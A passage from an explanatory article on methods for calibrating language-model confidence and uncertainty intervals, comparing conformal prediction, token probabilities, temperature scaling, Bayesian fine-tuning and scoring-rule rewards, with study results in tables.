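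A method can still guarantee coverage for a limited set of groups chosen beforehand, such as patients of a similar age. This helps only if the user can tell which group a new case belongs to, which she can't do for exceptions such as the animals without four legs.

*PICPIs* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead groups cases by the model's own prediction, which the user always knows. The method looks for ranges of predictions that contain the average outcome of the cases in them. For instance, among cases where a model gives a probability between 60% and 70%, the event should happen between 60% and 70% of the time. Under certain conditions the ranges narrow as data accumulate, but slowly. It takes roughly eight times as much data to halve the part of the width that comes from limited data. A system that always answers "four legs, 95% sure" would pass this test on ordinary pictures, so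 this method doesn't prevent overconfidence on the exceptions either.

### Getting more out of the model while it answers

Conformal prediction treats the model as a black box, but a user who can read the probabilities behind an answer may find that they show more uncertainty than the stated interval. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a power of ten and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled these to sum to one, then added them up, starting with the most likely value, until the total passed the requested confidence level. For example, if 10¹¹ has a probability of 50%, 10¹² has 30% and 10¹⁰ has 12%, those three add up to 92%, so the 90% range runs from 10¹⁰ to 10¹².

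| Level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated ranges | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Using token probabilities closed most of the gap in coverage and required no past questions. But it didn't guarantee coverage, and conformal prediction scored better at every level. Token probabilities also worked only for the OpenAI model, because the interfaces for the Anthropic and xAI models didn't provide enough of them.

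Temperature scaling adjusts a model's token probabilities when they are too concentrated. It raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. With T = 2, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% become 59%, 26% and 15%. A user chooses a single T by testing values on past questions with known answers, so the method requires those answers as well as the token probabilities. It never changes which answer is most likely, so it can make a wrong estimate less confident but can't correct it.

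Token probabilities are less useful for models that reason before they answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found an expected calibration error of 0.36 when they used the answer's average token probability as the model's confidence. The model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer had probabilities close to 1.

Repeating the whole process can reveal some of the uncertainty that a single attempt misses. If half of a model's attempts lead to 10⁹ and half to 10¹², each attempt may look certain, but together they show that the model has two candidates. Epstein and colleagues describe a procedure that draws many answers per question, takes their quantiles as the interval, and adjusts the randomness of the model's word choice until the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. They didn't run it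 because of the cost, since trying seven settings with 20 answers to each of 500 questions would take 70,000 queries.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation but requires access to a model's internal states. It trains a probe to predict the quantiles of the answers the model would give if asked repeatedly. The probe's 50%, 90% and 95% intervals contained close to those shares of the model's answers, but this doesn't show how often they contain the true value. If all the answers share a bias, as Zou and Liu found for regression coefficients, the probe will reproduce it.

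The remaining option, which needs no special access, is to ask for quantiles, such as a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. But asking for a 90% interval already means asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles, and in FermiEval the share of intervals that contained the truth hardly changed with the confidence level requested. Renda and colleagues likewise found that rewording the prompt made little difference.

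### Training on the choices of an ideal reasoner

Developers can also try to teach a model to combine its prior with the evidence correctly. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues studied this with a flight recommendation task in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026). In each of five rounds, the model receives the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights. It recommends one, then learns which one the user preferred.

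The user's choices follow fixed weights on the four features, and these weights are the hidden quantity. Each weight has one of five values, so there are up to 625 combinations. If the user prefers a slow, cheap flight to a fast, expensive one, that rules out some combinations but leaves many others.

The experimenters compared two copies of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, that Qiu and colleagues had fine-tuned for an earlier study. One copy trained on the flights the user actually preferred, and the other on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, including recommendations that turned out wrong. On new conversations, the copy trained on recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other copy. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is close to chance.

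This measure favors the copy trained on the program's recommendations, because it rewards agreement with the program and not success in picking the user's flight. Still, that copy could plausibly have an advantage, because the program's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. Early in a conversation, the true answer is a noisy training target because it depends on weights that the evidence doesn't yet reveal.

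However, the method doesn't directly teach calibrated confidence. A model that copied the program's recommendations perfectly would give each one a probability of 100%, even where the program rated it only slightly above the alternatives. Both trained copies put more probability on their chosen flight than the program's own choice rule did. But the uncertainty of the copy trained on recommendations followed the program's more closely than the other copy's did, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30.

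Tsvilodub and colleagues then used simple probes to read estimates of the user's weights from the middle layers of both copies. The estimates were more accurate in the copy trained on the program's recommendations. To test whether the copies used these estimates when making recommendations, the experimenters mixed in internal states typical of a different preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The copy trained on recommendations scored 77%, compared with 52% for the copy trained on true answers. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%.

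Another test fed each copy's decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the program rose from 84% to 86% for the copy trained on recommendations and from 69% to 78% for the copy trained on true answers. This second copy therefore had useful information about the user that it wasn't acting on. Exchanging internal states between the copies transferred part of the advantage, so training on recommendations seems to have improved both the copy's beliefs and how it used them.

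Two other small models showed the same pattern. But every test used the flight task, with the evidence reordered or made noisier, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to other problems. The method also needs an exact Bayesian solution to copy, and nobody has one for questions such as the average cholesterol of a group of patients.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train confidence using only the correct answers. Developers of reasoning models usually reward a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, which encourages guessing in the same way as right-or-wrong grading. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

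reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the reward for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating the true probability p that its answer is right. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

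The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score brings this problem back, even though that score is proper. If the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the average logarithmic penalty outweighs the reward for correctness, so a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a higher average reward.

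Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had only a partial observation. They compared the resulting model with one given ordinary right-or-wrong training.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind of question | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
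|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the calibration error almost exactly equaled the share of wrong answers, so the model must have stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, but the error was still 0.21 on other datasets. On those datasets, the model could also give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

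Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the experimenters told the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a separate model to judge the answers worked nearly as well as the new reward, with errors of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on others. This method leaves the original answers unchanged but requires running a second large model.

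### Does better confidence cost accuracy?

The reward favors the most accurate answer in theory, but it may still weaken the incentive to improve on hard questions during training. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% increases an ordinary reward by 0.05 on average, but increases p² by only 0.0075.

In later experiments from *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy under this reward peaked after about 400 training steps and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. In one case the model ended up stating only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, although a larger model didn't have this problem.

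In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three small models on math problems and compared ordinary training, Damani and colleagues' reward, and their own version of that reward. In their version, the model must state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward penalizes a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

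| Model | Math accuracy: ordinary / Damani / Lee and Lee | Calibration error on other subjects: ordinary / Damani / Lee and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% / 54.8% / 56.5% | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% / 66.0% / 66.1% | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) | 59.5% / 52.1% / 56.7% | 0.53 / 0.28 / 0.19 |

Damani and colleagues' reward reduced accuracy by anywhere from less than one point to more than seven. Lee and Lee's version lost less accuracy and was better calibrated on other subjects. Part of its advantage may come from a general push toward lower confidence, because the extra penalties make the reward no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the best average reward by stating 40%. That helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would make a well-calibrated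 model underconfident.

### Rewards for numerical estimates

A right-or-wrong reward suits names and dates better than measurements, because it ignores how far an estimate is from the truth. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to predict how much a change will speed up a program, using eight ordered ranges of speed. One of its rewards uses the continuous ranked probability score, which gives a penalty of 1/7 if the model puts all its probability one range away from the truth and 4/7 if it is four ranges away. The Brier score would penalize both mistakes equally.

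*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) derives a confidence score from the critic, a component of some reinforcement learning systems that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. If the reward shrinks as the numerical error grows, the critic's prediction indicates how accurate the estimate is likely to be. A user can rank estimates by reliability using this prediction, but would need past errors to convert it into a probability or an interval.

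*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) rewards a whole set of sampled answers for how well their distribution fits the truth. After this training, the spread of a model's answers matched its errors more closely than after training on correct answers or on squared error. The researchers still rescaled the spread before measuring the coverage of 90% intervals.

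### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | After a change of subject | What it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Past questions with known answers | The guarantee no longer holds | Interval width only |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities that many providers withhold | Not tested in FermiEval | The stated range |
| Temperature scaling | Token probabilities and known answers | T may no longer fit | The stated probabilities |
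| Repeated answers | Many queries | Any shared bias remains | Mainly the stated range |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | The model's weights and an exact Bayesian solution | Not tested beyond flights | The beliefs and their use |
| Reward with a scoring rule | The model's weights and many known answers | Calibration error falls but stays near 0.2 | Mainly the confidence, sometimes at a cost in accuracy |

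Combining several answers from a model can improve the estimate when the model's confidence is informative. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence, which was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

The methods can be combined. Conformal prediction can correct the intervals of a model that has already had calibration training, and it should then need to widen them less. For someone using a commercial model without access to its weights or token probabilities, the main options are conformal prediction and repeated answers. Only conformal prediction has a guarantee, but it requires past errors, and a user who asks about something nobody has measured has none on that subject. She has to use the model's errors on questions with known answers, which may be easier for the model.
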